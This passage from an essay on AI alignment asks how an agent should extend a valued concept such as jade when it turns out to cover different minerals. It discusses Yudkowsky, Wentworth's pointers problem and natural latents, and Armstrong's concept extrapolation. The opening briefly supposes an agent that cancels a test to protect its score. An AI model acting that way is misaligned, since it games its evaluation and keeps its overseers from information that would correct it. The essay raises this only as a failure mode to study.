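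A badly designed agent might try to avoid such discoveries, for example by cancelling the test if it expected the results to lower its score from 7 to 5. An agent that treats the merge as an open question has no reason to do this, because the test doesn't change the birds and can only help it choose between them.

### Structure, surface and reasons

The agent could value whatever has the same microstructure as the old samples. This works well when the structure explains everything the agent wanted from the thing, as it does for someone who buys a medicine and has no use for a pill that only looks the same. It works badly when people can describe the structure at more than one level, as they can with jade.

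A theatre that needs green stone for a set can go by surface properties, since the audience will see only the colour. But if an agent pays for anything that looks right, dealers have a reason to sell it the cheapest imitation. Heavy water passes for water in both appearance and formula, so neither test would stop someone from putting it in her fish tank. She can reject it by asking what she wanted the water for.

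An agent's reasons for valuing something can depend on what it is made of, so going back to those reasons is different from going by surface properties. Putnam observes that most people who wear a gold wedding ring care that it really is gold and doesn't just look like gold. Suppose chemists announced that what people call gold was two metals, both rare and both used in wedding rings for centuries. A couple who wanted what custom requires would have no reason to replace their ring, whichever metal it contained. They might feel cheated if it turned out to be brass, but someone who treasured the ring only because her husband gave it to her would not.

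In effect, this policy is explication judged by the agent's purposes. It fails when the agent doesn't know its reasons for valuing the thing, or when those reasons conflict. A collector may have loved green stones since childhood for no further reason, and may invent one if someone presses her.

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, suggests a default for such cases. When X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that the universe contains no real heat and despair, or they could conclude that heat is real and is made of moving particles. He recommends the second response but admits that someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent.

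Yudkowsky's default works best when one old thing corresponds to one new thing, and he recognises that a split is harder. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as a single good, and then learned that the two were different, they might decide that there are two valuable kinds of warmth, or they might come to feel differently about one of them. If the old samples of jade included both nephrite and jadeite, the default gives both minerals the value of jade. If the samples were all nephrite, it gives that value to nephrite and leaves open whether jadeite should have it too.

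He adds that we needn't rescue a theory we adopted by mistake. Suppose the people who value warmth had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric made warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they should go back to their feelings about warmth and start again from there, rather than look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. A collector who came to prize jade because she thought it cured kidney disease could do the same, by asking how she would have felt about the stone if nobody had told her it did.

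Averaging over the readings lets an agent act when it knows neither its reasons nor the right extension, but it requires a common unit and lets an unlikely reading outweigh the others if the quantities involved are large enough. Asking the person who set the goal avoids both problems, if that person is available and has a view. The museum's director may never have thought about jadeite, in which case LaPorte would say that her answer is a decision. The agent can still use that answer, because it needs her authority rather than a fact about what the word already meant. A careless answer would be a bigger problem, as would one influenced by how the agent phrased the question.

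### What do a person's values point to?

In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment theorist John Wentworth describes how asking people what they value can fail. An AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks worlds low when she sees mass graves in the news, but she can't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that she prefers massacres to stay hidden. Similarly, an agent that showed the museum's director photographs of green bangles might learn only which ones photograph well.

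Wentworth traces this failure to a feature of human values. People care about latent variables, things such as trees and other people's happiness that they infer from what they see and hear rather than observe directly. They care about the actual state of these things, not just their own estimates. Someone who wants a friend to be happy isn't satisfied if the friend merely looks happy. The pointers problem is to say what in the world, or in another agent's model of it, corresponds to the variables in a person's model, though sometimes nothing does. For example, if a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, an AI designed to help her has to decide what to do.

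An AI that adopts her model will predict badly wherever her model is wrong. If it uses its own model, that model may not contain the things she values. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that nobody should impose a general solution from outside, because people have preferences about how their own values are translated. The case of the three collectors fits this argument, since they need different translations even though their models are the same.

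In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which a variable in one model must have a counterpart in another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Once you know the value of either agent's variable, you learn nothing more about one part by observing the other. Alice's variable is a natural latent if you can also work out its value from either part alone.

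Their standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable region of the gas. Once you know it, the motion of the molecules in one region gives you almost no further information about a distant region. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

The theorem is that Alice can be sure Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's variable has to account for everything the two parts have in common. If Alice can work out her variable from either part alone, it is something the parts have in common, so Bob's variable must determine it. The converse holds because Bob could use either part itself as his variable, and this is sure to determine Alice's variable only if she can work hers out from each part alone. Wentworth and Lorell show that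 the result still holds with small errors, which matters because most interesting examples are approximate.

Suppose someone breaks a boulder in two, and the halves have nothing in common except the mineral they are made of. The mineral is a natural latent, since you can identify it from either half and it accounts for every connection between them. "Jade", in the sense that covers both nephrite and jadeite, is not a natural latent, because someone who knows only that the boulder is jade can still learn about one half's density by measuring the other's. But for collectors who had seen only nephrite, "jade" and "nephrite" picked out the same boulders, so their concept of jade corresponded to a natural latent and translates perfectly for the boulders they had seen. The theorem doesn't determine whether that concept should extend to jadeite. It also doesn't show that people value natural latents,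 and a carver may care more about how tough a stone is than about which mineral it is.

Levine calls natural latents "a first answer" to the question of whether minds that predict the same things must have concepts they can translate, though Wentworth and Lorell themselves note that a natural latent doesn't always exist. Levine also mentions a second approach, Eisenstat's condensation, which concerns how an agent's concepts emerge from what it needs for prediction.

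People still disagree about how many human concepts a very different mind would share. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth expects that it would share most of them, but gives about a 10 to 20 per cent chance to the opposite view, which he attributes to Yudkowsky. A commenter there expects an AI to have a concept of electrons much like ours, but perhaps none that matches "easy to understand", because that depends on what human minds find easy. If so, an AI could learn to recognise nephrite and jadeite more easily than it could learn what makes a stone worth having.

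### Extending a concept safely

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, asks how to extend a concept beyond the cases that defined it. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls it "model splintering" when the features or concepts an agent has relied on break down. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he helped to write, describes the remedy as taking a concept or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one, and argues that AI alignment requires this. *concept extrapolation key posts* gives the extreme example of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields, and points out that no amount of training data will cover every case an agent might meet.

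This aim suits the museum's agent better than finding the closest match between two models, since the closest match may still be wrong. But someone has to define a safe extension. A cautious rule is to prefer actions that are acceptable under every candidate extension. When the agent is buying jade, this rule favours a narrow extension, because nephrite is the only stone that all three candidates include. If the agent instead had to protect the jade at a building site and crush the other stones for gravel, the same rule would favour a wide extension, and the agent would spare jadeite and serpentine as well as nephrite.

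The rule may leave the agent at the building site with very little gravel. Sometimes it doesn't determine what to do. If the dealer had only jadeite and serpentine to sell, neither would count as jade on every reading, and the agent would have to ask the director, take a risk or buy nothing.
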